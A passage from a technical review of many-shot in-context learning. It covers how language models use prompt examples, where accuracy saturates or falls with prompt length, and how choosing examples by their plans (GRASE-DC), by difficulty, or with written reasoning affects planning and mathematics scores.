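Bertsch and colleagues found strong evidence that models look up examples in the prompt when doing classification. They mainly tested a version of Llama 2 7B with a context window of 80,000 tokens. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised its accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points across five classification datasets, and on some datasets accuracy was still rising after 2,000 examples.

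They then divided the examples into blocks and let each example attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt. The test question could still attend to everything. On BANKING77, which has 77 categories of customer query, blocks of 50 examples gave 95% of the accuracy of full attention, and the other datasets needed blocks of similar size. With fewer than 10 examples per block, accuracy was close to zero. Once the blocks were large enough, adding more of them raised accuracy considerably, even though this did not let any example attend to more of the others.

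In this set-up, each example attends directly to at most 199 others, or about 5,500 tokens of BANKING77. The test question benefits from access to thousands of examples, but the examples hardly need to attend to one another. A system could therefore process them in short batches, or search for relevant examples and give the model only those. The same study supports the second option. The original Llama 2, which has a window of only 4,000 tokens, reached 93.2% on BANKING77 when a keyword search selected the examples for each question. The version with the 80,000-token window reached at most 88.1% with random examples. The short-window model also scored higher on three of the other four datasets.

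Blocks do not isolate examples completely, since information can pass from block to block as it moves up the layers. The mix of examples within a block also matters. Sorting the Clinic-150 examples by category, so that neighbours had the same label, lowered accuracy with 1,169 examples by 25.7 points. Random reordering mattered much less in long prompts than in short ones, although *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* reports that order matters more when the examples contain written reasoning.

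Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, devised a test for telling the two kinds of task apart. For each test question, they removed either the 10% of examples most similar to it or the 10% least similar, and compared the resulting scores. Their sample learning ratio averages this comparison over seven prompt lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens:

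SLR = average of (score without the least similar 10%) / (score without the most similar 10%)

If a model scores 80% without the least similar examples and 60% without the most similar ones, the ratio is 1.33, which indicates that the model relies on looking up similar examples. The ratio was high for classification tasks and close to 1 for mathematics, summarisation and most of the logic puzzles. On two classification tasks, the most similar 10% of the examples worked about as well as the full set.

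Their benchmark, ManyICLBench, has five lookup tasks and 11 tasks that they describe as requiring all the examples. The average scores behave very differently as the prompt grows:

| Model | Tasks | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | Lookup | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| | All examples | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Lookup | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
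| | All examples | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Mistral Large | Lookup | 49.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 61.9 |
| | All examples | 61.5 | 60.9 | 50.0 | 16.7 |

The name of the second group is somewhat misleading, because we would expect a ratio of 1 whether the model combined all the examples or used none of them. Zou and colleagues compared prompts with new examples to prompts that repeated the same ones, and found that some tasks in this group gained little from the new examples. The nearly flat scores of Qwen2 72B are at least as consistent with not using the examples as with combining them.

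Nobody seems to have calculated the ratio for a planning task. Planning is probably closer to the second group, since a new problem usually needs a plan that isn't in any of the examples. But there are so few small Blocksworld problems that a prompt with hundreds of them may well contain a near-match.

### Why each further example adds less

Some of the shrinkage is unavoidable, because even a perfect learner gains less from the hundredth example than from the first. *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* (Joo and Klabjan, 2025) compares in-context learning with such a learner, called the Bayes-optimal learner. This learner knows how the problems were generated and weighs every possible rule by its probability given the examples, so it makes the best prediction the examples allow.

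They measure efficiency by the number of examples needed. Let N(r) be the smallest number of examples with which a learner's expected error is no greater than r. The performance ratio is then

R(r) = N_model(r) / N_optimal(r)

A ratio of 1.5 means the model needs 50% more examples than the optimal learner to do equally well. For modest targets, which took about 19 examples on average, the ratio was at most 1.1. It rose to about 1.2 for more demanding targets and about 1.45 for the best performance the model could reach.

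The reason they give starts from a division of the error into three parts:

error = noise + Bayes risk + excess risk

The model's total error has three parts. Noise is the part that nobody can predict. Bayes risk is the uncertainty that remains for the optimal learner, and it falls with every informative example. Excess risk is the model's additional error, which stopped shrinking after a few examples in the experiments. To match the optimal learner's total error, the model therefore needs more examples, to lower the Bayes risk enough to offset its excess risk.

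The number of extra examples needed depends on how much information they add. Joo and Klabjan prove that the information they add about the next answer, beyond what the prompt already contains, must exceed the excess risk. Later examples repeat much of what earlier ones revealed, so each adds less new information and more are needed. The proof assumes that the excess risk stays above some minimum, as it did in the experiments.

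A simplified case from the paper shows how quickly this can happen. Let the Bayes risk be C/√t after t examples and the excess risk a constant ε. To bring the sum down to q, the optimal learner needs C²/q² examples and the model needs C²/(q − ε)². With C = 1 and ε = 0.02, the numbers are:

| Target error q | Optimal learner | Model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 25 | 31 | 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 157 | 1.6 |
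| 0.05 | 400 | 1,112 | 2.8 |
| 0.03 | 1,112 | 10,000 | 9.0 |

At a target of 0.02 or less, no number of examples is enough.

The experiment is very stylised. Joo and Klabjan trained a model with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch to predict points on random wavy curves from other, noisy points on the same curve, so it has no knowledge of language. Training prompts had 50 points and test prompts had 100, and anything above 40 counted as many-shot. The optimal learner can be computed exactly in this setting, but not for Trip Planning or Blocksworld.

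The study also explains why the gain shrinks but not why it reverses, because the model's error kept decreasing as examples were added. Excess risk rose sharply only when prompts were more than about twice as long as the training prompts.

### Where accuracy falls

Many of the reported reversals are less clear than they appear. Upasani and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on BANKING77 flattened at 50 to 70 examples per category, or 3,850 to 5,390 in total. The 5,390 examples fill the model's 128,000-token window, so the plateau is at the end of the measured range. In one comparison, accuracy still rose from 80.8% to 82.3% between 50 and 70 examples per category, though reordering the examples could change it by two to three points.

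Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy did fall on the largest prompt. In ManyICLBench, the closely related Llama 3.1 70B dropped sharply at the same length, repeating its reasoning and making arithmetic errors that it had avoided with shorter prompts. Zou and colleagues suspect that it had too little training on long prompts, since the long texts used in one stage of Llama 3.1's training averaged only about 38,000 tokens. If so, the drop would resemble the rise in excess risk that Joo and Klabjan's small model showed beyond its training length.

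Another result from Upasani and colleagues is harder to attribute to prompt length. They chose the examples in each category that were most similar to the test question. One such example per category, 77 in total, gave an accuracy of 83.4%, slightly higher than 5,390 random examples did. With 70 per category, also 5,390 in total, accuracy fell to 67.4%, about 15 points below the random examples. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, but selecting the most similar examples from every category also fills the prompt with the wrong answers that are easiest to confuse with the right one. If the examples were listed category by category, the harm from sorting that Bertsch and colleagues observed would have added to the effect.

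On GPQA, examples with worked reasoning helped Llama 3.3 70B up to four examples, but adding more lowered its accuracy. Upasani and colleagues suggest that long chains of thought compete for attention. The prompts were not especially long, at 14,700 tokens for 32 examples. The exact number of examples at which accuracy peaks is uncertain, because the test set had at most 198 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.6 points.

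*AdapShot* tested Qwen2.5 7B on seven tasks. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answers. A dash means the computer ran out of memory.

| Task | 0 examples | 8 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 20.3 | 54.1 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 16.9 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 54.2 | 55.0 |
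| PIQA (everyday physics) | 29.8 | 31.8 | 56.0 | 52.2 | – |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 9.5 | 8.9 | 30.9 | 23.6 | – |
| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 1.2 | 35.0 | 48.3 | 23.2 | – |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 13.6 | 10.7 | 14.6 | 45.6 | – |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 45.6 | 30.5 | 45.0 | 58.1 | – |

Four of the seven tasks decline after 256 examples, and MathQA loses more than half its score. But SVAMP's score triples over the same interval, so there is no general limit at 256. Many of the scores must also depend on whether replies are in the expected form. QNLI has two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. Its score of 20% without examples means that many replies matched neither answer. The later declines could mean that such replies became common again.

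Llama 3.1 8B's three-point drop on the science quiz OpenBookQA is even weaker evidence. If *AdapShot* used the standard 500-question test set, the difference has a standard error of about 2.7 points and could easily be due to chance.

Translation accuracy also saturates early, even in much longer context windows. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) tested models on languages with little training data and found that most of the gain came within about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples. Accuracy then levelled off or fell, although the window could hold a million tokens.

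Even a few examples can cause interference. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple instruction to work step by step with prompts that contained three of the model's own successful solutions. On a mathematics test, the solutions reduced the accuracy of Ministral 3 8B from 87.5% to 68.1% but raised that of Gemma 4 E4B from 67.7% to 77.9%. A prompt with three examples is short by current standards, so the content or style of the solutions is a more likely cause of Ministral's loss than the prompt's length.

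### Making the prompt longer without adding information

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether length itself hurts performance. They inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the facts and the question in each problem. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and programming, as well as a simple task of adding up variables.

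With essays as filler, Mistral 7B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 70.6% to 35.5% at 26,250 tokens. Accuracy can fall even when a model can still find the facts. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 out of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2% lower. Mistral's mathematics score at the longest length rose back to 66.7% when it first copied out the relevant facts and then solved the problem from this copy alone.

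To remove any distraction, the team then replaced the essays with blank space. In another test, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, but the facts and the question stayed just as far apart. Accuracy still fell. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama lost 50 points on adding variables, and the smallest loss for either model on any task was 7.9 points.

Blank space hurt the performance of larger commercial models less. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost seven points on school mathematics and one on general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 gained six on mathematics. Claude lost 67.6 points on general knowledge, but its results need some caution because the published figures for adding variables and for programming are identical at every length, which suggests a copying error.

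Liu disputes that these last two tests measure the effect of length. In Liu's experiments, a small model has to find one statement, such as one giving a secret code number for "river", and repeat the number. With neutral text around the statement, Qwen2.5 1.5B was right at least 96% of the time at up to 32,000 tokens. Adding other statements with the same wording reduced this to between 11% and 21%. The drop came mainly from statements that gave a different number for the same noun. In prompts of 2,048 tokens, one such statement typically cut the probability of the right number to a quarter of its value in a short prompt, and six or more cut it to about 3%. Statements that shared only the wording had little effect.

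Masking 32,000 tokens of filler lowered the model's score on this task by 46 points, while leaving the filler visible did not lower it. Liu attributes the drop to the long gaps in position that masking creates, which were absent from the model's training. Blank space is also an unusual input. On general-knowledge questions, 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered a model's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, while masked text lowered it to 53.9% and blank space to 36.0%.

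Liu's criticism weakens the evidence from masking and blank space but not the essay results, because essays are ordinary visible text. The two studies also test different abilities. Repeating a number is much easier than solving a mathematics problem, and Liu did not test general-knowledge questions with visible text beyond 4,096 tokens. Rival information is clearly more harmful than length when a model has to find something, but length alone probably does some harm, at least to small models, if the task also requires reasoning.

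More recent models still lose accuracy in long prompts, though usually from a mix of causes. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. As the input grew, the models became significantly worse at learning patterns and tracking a changing state. Tracking state matters for planning because each action changes which actions are allowed next. *LEAPS* also found that training that improves a model's reasoning often makes the model worse at these long-context tasks.

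In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning about networks, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at every length from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, but the test was too small to rule out chance as the cause. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 became less accurate at much shorter lengths, beyond 16,000 tokens, and made the least use of evidence in the middle of the prompt.

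The effect of difficulty is easy to mistake for the effect of length. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), GPT-5.5 remained accurate up to 16 steps of deduction and then declined, while Claude Opus 4.7 was close to guessing at 22 steps. Problems with more steps also had longer prompts, so the results do not separate the two causes. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping its artificial tasks at 128,000 tokens. Several leading models did well on the easier versions, but performance collapsed for all of them as the tasks became harder.

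### Saturation and interference in planning

None of these studies tested classical planning problems or itineraries, but they help to narrow down the possible explanations for the planning curves.

Gemini 1.5 Pro gained only about five points between five and 800 trip-planning examples. The inefficient learning that Joo and Klabjan describe is too small an effect to explain this, because at a ratio of 1.45, an optimal learner would still need about 550 examples to match what the model learns from 800. A better explanation is that five examples had already conveyed most of what examples can convey, such as the answer format and how to count travel days. The remaining errors would then come from the search for a valid order of cities, which more solved trips do little to improve. The results on large Blocksworld problems also support this explanation, since examples of equal size did not help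 there.

Redundant examples should leave accuracy unchanged, so they don't explain why GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash become less accurate after 20 examples. Twenty trip-planning examples total only about 8,800 tokens. Du and colleagues saw losses at that length in small models, so length may have an effect, although GPT-4o's losses were modest.

Competition between statements in the prompt is at least as plausible an explanation. Trip-planning problems draw on the same European cities, so a long prompt may specify many different lengths of stay in Florence, only one of which applies to the new trip. In Blocksworld, other problems may place a block with the same name somewhere else. Competing statements of this kind hurt performance most in Liu's experiments. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed no clear loss in accuracy on Trip Planning with the same kind of examples, so it was presumably better at keeping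 the problems separate.

One could test this by renaming the cities or blocks in the examples so that none of the names appears in the new problem. The number of examples would stay the same, and their length would barely change. If accuracy no longer fell after 20 examples, that would mean the shared names had caused the drop.

The gains in Mini-Grid may depend more on looking up similar layouts. Removing the most similar 10% of the examples, as Zou and colleagues did, would test this. If accuracy then fell sharply, a short prompt with well-chosen layouts might do as well as one with hundreds of examples.

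## Choosing examples by the plan they contain

Most of the planning curves came from prompts with randomly chosen examples. If a few well-chosen examples work as well as hundreds of random ones, a curve that levels off may reflect the choice of examples as much as their number.

### Selection in long prompts

The main evidence against careful selection comes from Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets covering translation, summarisation, reasoning and classification. In prompts with 64 examples, they compared random selection with four alternatives: the examples most similar to the test question, a deliberately varied set, a set ordered from easy to hard, and hard examples only.

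Each of the four alternatives was compared with random selection in 54 tests, one for every combination of model and dataset. Similarity did significantly better in five tests, variety in seven, and the two methods based on difficulty in three each, for a total of 18 out of 216, or 8%. Thirteen of those 18 were in classification, where a model can often find the answer in a similar example. In the other three kinds of task, the alternatives did significantly better in five of 156 tests, about what chance would produce.

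Baek and colleagues explain this by coverage. They represented each example as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and measured the volume that the examples in a prompt enclose. In almost every task, 64 examples already enclosed over 80% of the full dataset's volume, regardless of how they were selected. Similar examples helped in short prompts, but the advantage shrank as the prompts grew.

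They conclude that the difficulty now is collecting enough examples to fill the window. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, adding 1,500 synthetic examples raised the average score on 15 datasets from 0.574 to 0.601, while using the best selection method for each dataset gave an average of only 0.586. But scores generally began to fall once the examples took up more than a quarter of the window, although the team had to repeat examples to make some of the prompts that long.

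Other researchers have found that selecting examples gives a modest advantage in prompts of similar size. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* describes a method that picks one set of examples for all test questions. The method estimates how training on each example would change a small model, then searches for a set whose average effect matches that of the full training data. Across nine datasets and prompts of 4 to 128 examples, these sets beat random ones by an average of 4% on two large open models and by about 2% on five others.

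Golchin and colleagues combined 20 examples similar to the test question with up to 180 random ones, which generally worked better than random examples alone. In a test of choosing the right software tool, similar examples alone brought no improvement, but adding them to random ones still helped. None of these three studies includes a planning task.

### Similar problems with different plans

The wording of a planning problem is a poor guide to its solution. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a pile of 100 blocks. The goals "put b1 on the table" and "put b100 on the table" differ by one word, but one block is at the top of the pile and the other is at the bottom. If b1 is at the top, its plan has two actions, unstack and put down, while the plan for b100 is empty because b100 is already on the table. For b99, just above b100, the hand must first remove 98 other blocks, so the plan has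 198 actions.

The team also measured how well the similarity of two problem descriptions predicts the similarity of their plans, using 100 test problems and 400 possible examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the correlation was only 0.17 when they compared descriptions by shared words, and 0.29 with the best of three models that represent the meaning of a text as numbers. The coverage argument may therefore fail in planning, because 64 random problems could cover nearly every kind of description in a dataset and still miss many kinds of plan.

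Accuracy follows the same pattern. With random examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved at most 43% of Blocksworld problems, compared with at most 41% with examples that had similar descriptions. In Mini-Grid, using examples with similar descriptions lowered the best score from 58% to 49%.

To find out how much similar plans could help, Zhao and colleagues ranked examples by how similar their plans were to the test problem's reference plan. The method is no use in practice because it requires the answer, but it raised the best Blocksworld score to 67%. Its advantage over random examples grew from seven points with one example to 31 points with 100. The gap might still close in a full context window, since 100 examples take up only about 40,000 tokens, but there is no sign of that in these scores.

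### How GRASE-DC works

A new problem comes without a plan, so the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, GRASE-DC, starts from the model's own attempt. The name stands for generative re-sampling of action sequence similar exemplars, with dynamic clustering. It has four steps:

1. **Draft.** The model receives random examples, typically ten, and writes a plan for the test problem. The plan may well be wrong.
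2. **Rank.** A program reduces the draft to its action names, so that "unstack A from B, put down A" becomes "unstack, put down". It compares this sequence with the plan of every available example and ranks the examples by similarity.
3. **Cluster.** The program discards every example that scores less than one standard deviation above the average. It keeps all those more than three standard deviations above, groups the rest by the similarity of their plans, and takes at most two from each group.
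4. **Prompt again.** The model receives the chosen examples and writes a new plan.

Without the third step, the method is called GRASE and uses a fixed number of top-ranked examples. Clustering removes near-duplicates and lets the number of examples vary from problem to problem.

The ranking uses a measure called action-sequence similarity:

similarity = L² / (m × n)

Here m and n are the lengths of the two plans, and L is the length of the longest run of consecutive actions that appears in both. The score is the fraction of the first plan that this run covers times the fraction of the second that it covers, so only plans with identical sequences of action names score 1.

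The three-block plan from the first section has six actions: unstack, put down, pick up, stack, pick up, stack. The four-action plan "unstack, put down, pick up, stack" shares a run of four actions with it and scores 16/24, or 0.67. Another four-action plan, "unstack, put down, unstack, put down", shares a run of only two and scores 4/24, or 0.17.

A test problem in the paper's appendix shows that the example with the most similar description and the example with the most similar plan can be different. The problem has six blocks and a ten-action plan. The example with the most similar description also has six blocks, but its eight-action plan shares only a run of six actions with the test problem's plan, for a score of 36/80, or 0.45. The example with the most similar plan has five blocks and scores 1. Its plan and the test problem's plan both take three blocks off a tower, move the fourth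 directly onto one of them, and then put another block on top.

The measure ignores which block each action moves. Zhao and colleagues tried a more detailed version that compares the changes each action makes, such as leaving the hand empty. It did somewhat better on 100 Blocksworld problems, but they kept the simpler measure because it also works outside PDDL.

### Accuracy with chosen examples

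The table shows Gemini 1.5 Pro's best percentage score with each method across all the prompt sizes the team tried. The last column gives the scores for examples ranked by the reference plan.

| Domain | Random | Similar description | GRASE | GRASE-DC | Reference plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 43 | 41 | 58 | 59.3 | 67 |
| Mini-Grid | 58 | 49 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 75 |
| Tetris | 5.7 | 7 | 16 | 43.7 | 47 |
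| Logistics | 20.7 | 38.7 | 26 | 37 | 40 |
| Trip Planning | 39.7 | 38 | 51.3 | – | 50 |

In Blocksworld, better examples can clearly replace more examples. One example chosen by GRASE gave 50.7% accuracy, higher than any number of random examples up to 100, and four gave 58%. GRASE's gains in Mini-Grid and Logistics, 6.3 and 5.3 points, are only about one and a half times their standard errors, but they are probably real because GRASE beat random selection at all six prompt sizes in both domains.

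Clustering made the largest difference in Tetris, where it raised the best score from 16% to 43.7%. With random examples, nearly all of the model's Tetris plans are wrong, so the top-ranked examples may all resemble the same mistaken draft. Taking only a few from each cluster would make it more likely that some examples resemble a correct plan.

Zhao and colleagues report an overall gain of about 11 to 40 points from GRASE-DC, with 27.3% fewer examples on average. The gain in best score was 16 points in Blocksworld and Logistics, 38 in Tetris, and only five in Mini-Grid. But in Mini-Grid, GRASE-DC reached its best score with an average of 16 examples, while the best random prompt used 100.

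Logistics is the exception, since choosing examples with similar descriptions worked as well there as GRASE-DC. The researchers point out that the objects in this domain largely determine the actions. For instance, only one action moves an airplane between airports, so problems with similar objects tend to have similar plans.

How examples are selected can also affect whether accuracy rises or falls as more are added. In Trip Planning, accuracy with random examples peaked at 39.7% with 20 examples and fell to 33.3% with 100, according to the detailed scores. (A figure caption in the same paper gives the peak as 40 examples.) With GRASE, accuracy rose from 45% with 20 examples to 51.3% with 100, so prompt length alone cannot explain the fall with random examples.

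In Blocksworld, GRASE's accuracy fell from 58% with four examples to 49% with 100. But when the ranking used the reference plan, accuracy was still 66% with 100 examples. The drop therefore seems to come from flawed drafts, which lead to worse choices of examples, rather than from the number of examples.

The method helped most on Blocksworld problems with eight to 20 blocks, where the examples all had three to seven. With random examples, accuracy was at most 16% and fell to 7.7% with 100 examples, and the model solved no problems of some sizes, such as 16 and 19 blocks. GRASE-DC reached 40.7% with an average of 14 examples. Oddly, ranking examples by the reference plan instead of the model's draft achieved only 20.3%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a draft leads to examples that suit the model's own approach, whereas the reference plan may solve the problem differently.

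GRASE generally improved results for other models too. With examples chosen by GRASE, Llama 3.1 70B did about as well in Blocksworld as GPT-4 Turbo did with random ones. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters stayed at or below 3%, so selecting examples cannot make up for a model being too weak to plan.

### Extra calls, validators and rules

GRASE-DC requires an extra call to the model for each test problem, and each repetition adds another. The team also trained a small network to predict plan similarity without a draft. At its best, the network kept 95% of GRASE's performance with about two-thirds of the computation.

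Some variants add a validator that checks the draft plan, and only the problems that fail go through a second round. With a validator and one repetition, GRASE-DC solved 80% of the Blocksworld problems. Some of this gain comes from more attempts. When the model received new random examples after a failure, its best score rose from 43% to 54%, compared with 64% when GRASE chose the new examples. Selection therefore accounts for about 10 of the 21 points gained in the simplest version with a validator.

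Stating the rules in the prompt may help as much as choosing examples. In the 2025 study by Bohnet and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 57.2% with the domain file and 16 random examples, about the same as GRASE's 58% with four chosen examples and no domain file. Having Gemini criticise and revise its own plans, without a validator, raised its score to 79.5%.

No published test seems to combine the domain file with examples chosen by their plans. If chosen examples help mainly by showing the rules in action, the gains from the file and the examples would overlap. Whether they overlap matters for newer tests, such as the one in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), whose printed Blocksworld prompt has the full rules and one solved example.

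Agents that act step by step can also select examples from their own past runs. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves runs by the structure of the scene, so it can reuse the cutting steps from making a sandwich when it makes a burger. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) ranks runs by how often the agent succeeds when given them as examples, because some successful runs contain bad decisions that the agent would copy.

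### Easy and hard examples

Examples can also be chosen by difficulty. In Blocksworld, hard examples are not the best preparation for hard problems. Bohnet and colleagues split the problems by difficulty and also tested examples that were easier or harder than the test problem. Easy problems have three to seven blocks in Blocksworld or one to two packages in Logistics, and hard problems have eight to nine blocks or three to five packages. The longer prompts had 70 examples in Blocksworld and 30 in Logistics, and the scores are percentages.

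| Test problems | Model | 1 easy example | Many easy | 1 hard example | Many hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, easy | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.0 | 46.3 | 39.0 | 38.3 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26.4 | 35.7 | 32.9 | 27.6 |
| Blocksworld, hard | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.6 | 36.3 | 20.3 | 18.4 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13.7 | 23.3 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| Logistics, easy | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35.3 | 56.4 | 57.6 | 62.7 |
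| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.3 | 12.7 | 26.7 | 19.7 |
| Logistics, hard | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.0 | 11.3 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

In Blocksworld, increasing the number of easy examples from one to 70 helped both models on easy and hard problems. The same increase in hard examples didn't help either model on either kind of problem. On the hard problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro did almost twice as well with 70 easy examples as with 70 hard ones, a difference of about five standard errors. But hard examples are also longer, so the experiment does not separate the effect of difficulty from that of prompt length.

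In Logistics, by contrast, hard examples gave both models higher scores on the easy problems. On the hard problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores varied too little, from 7% to 11.3%, to show that either kind of example works better.

The difference between the domains may come from which actions an example shows. A simple delivery within one city uses only trucks, so it doesn't show how to load or fly an airplane. A problem with several packages is more likely to include those actions. In Blocksworld, even a three-block problem can require all four actions, so a hard example adds length but no new rules.

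Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test on Trip Planning, using five examples with either two fewer or two more cities than the test problem. Easier examples generally worked better, but GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash did better with harder examples on trips of five to eight cities. The benchmark's trips have three to ten cities, so only trips of five to eight have both easier and harder examples available. Unless the team generated additional problems, harder examples worked better for these two models across the whole range where the two kinds could be compared, and the general advantage of easier examples comes from the other models.

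How much easier the examples are than the test problems may also matter. Seventy easy examples helped Gemini 1.5 Pro on problems with eight or nine blocks, but in tests by Zhao and colleagues with eight to 20 blocks, four worked best. Training shows a comparable effect. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that models trained on easy problems do worse on hard ones as the gap in difficulty widens, and that the same happens when models trained on hard problems are tested on easy ones.

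Bohnet and colleagues suggest that a mixture of easy and hard examples might work best, though they did not test one. GRASE-DC may already favour the harder examples in an easy pool, because its formula penalises differences in length between the draft plan and the example. For a 20-action draft plan, an eight-action example can score at most 0.4, while a 16-action example can score up to 0.8. Some of the 25-point gain on large Blocksworld problems could therefore come from choosing longer plans rather than more similar ones. Ranking the examples by plan length alone would show how much of the gain comes from length.

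## Examples that include written reasoning

Most planning prompts in the studies above pair each problem with only its plan. An example can also include the reasoning that leads to the answer. For the three-block problem in the first section, the reasoning could list the conditions each action needs and the state it leaves behind, as the table does. A model given only the six actions has to infer why the hand puts A down before it picks up C.

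Each example then has three parts, a problem x, a chain of thought C and an answer y, and the model writes its own chain of thought C′ before its answer y′:

(C′, y′) = LLM(x′ | (x₁, C₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, Cₙ, yₙ))

Written reasoning makes examples much longer. A geometry problem with its reasoning can be about 30 times as long as a BANKING77 query, and 128 such problems fill roughly 100,000 tokens. Some datasets include the reasoning. When it is missing, a model can write it. For example, *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) describes sampling several chains of thought for each problem and keeping those that end in the correct answer.

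### Up to 128 worked solutions

The most thorough study of such prompts is *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, which Chung, Liu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their reasoning tasks were school word problems, competition mathematics sorted by topic, and DetectiveQA, which asks questions about detective novels and supplies the evidence. They compared these with four classification tasks that had no written reasoning. They tested four ordinary models from the Llama and Qwen2.5 families and four reasoning models (Qwen3 8B and 14B, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1), and later added OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A program checked each final answer against the reference answer.

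The ordinary models improved steadily on classification as the prompt grew, but their scores on the reasoning tasks were unstable and often fell. Even Llama 3.3 70B lost accuracy, so small size does not explain the falls. In the GPQA test by Upasani and colleagues, the same model stopped benefiting from worked reasoning after four examples. However, the chart behind this comparison rescales every curve to the same spread, so a one-point change looks as large as a 20-point fall. The raw geometry scores show no clear decline. Qwen2.5 14B scored 58.4% with 16 examples and 57.4% with 90, while Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.6% to 32.8%.

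The reasoning models mostly became more accurate with more examples. QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently on mathematics, and Qwen3 14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.18% with 16 examples to 73.07% with 128. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two models with the most complete results.

| Task | Model | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | GPT-5.2 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
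| | Qwen3 14B | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Geometry | GPT-5.2 | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| | Qwen3 14B | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| DetectiveQA | GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| | Qwen3 14B | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |

Qwen3 14B's accuracy on geometry falls slightly from 16 to 64 examples, and its whole gain comes in the final doubling of examples. The percentages are consistent with a test of 479 questions, which would make the rise about 2.3 standard errors. GPT-5.2 stays near 75% on the same task regardless of the number of examples.

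On DetectiveQA, Qwen3 14B's score falls by five questions and GPT-5.2's rises by eight. The percentages suggest a test set of only 154 questions, so either change could be chance, although GPT-5.2 did improve at every step.

The best evidence for a steady gain comes from a second run on number theory, in which Chung and colleagues drew new examples and averaged over five random orders. Qwen3 14B's score then rose at every doubling, from 86.3% to 91.2%. The zigzags in the table may therefore be partly due to the order of the examples.

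None of the published tables includes a score without examples, so a rise in score between 16 and 128 examples could be a recovery from a drop caused by the first 16. Several other studies have found that reasoning models perform worse when given a few examples.

### What the model takes from the reasoning

Chung and colleagues argue that reasoning models learn a procedure from the prompt instead of searching it for a match. As evidence, they report that Qwen3 14B's accuracy on geometry with 128 examples fell from 73.1% to 65.8% when they switched off its long reasoning (thinking mode). But thinking tends to help on mathematics even without examples, and they did not publish the same comparison for a short prompt. It is therefore unclear whether thinking makes the examples more useful or raises accuracy with or without them.

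With thinking on, the model also wrote 24% fewer thinking tokens on geometry with 128 examples than with 16. The team attributes this to the model needing less deliberation once it has learned the procedure. The longer prompt could also have this effect. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that added context can shorten a model's reasoning, and one of its tests puts 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before the problem.

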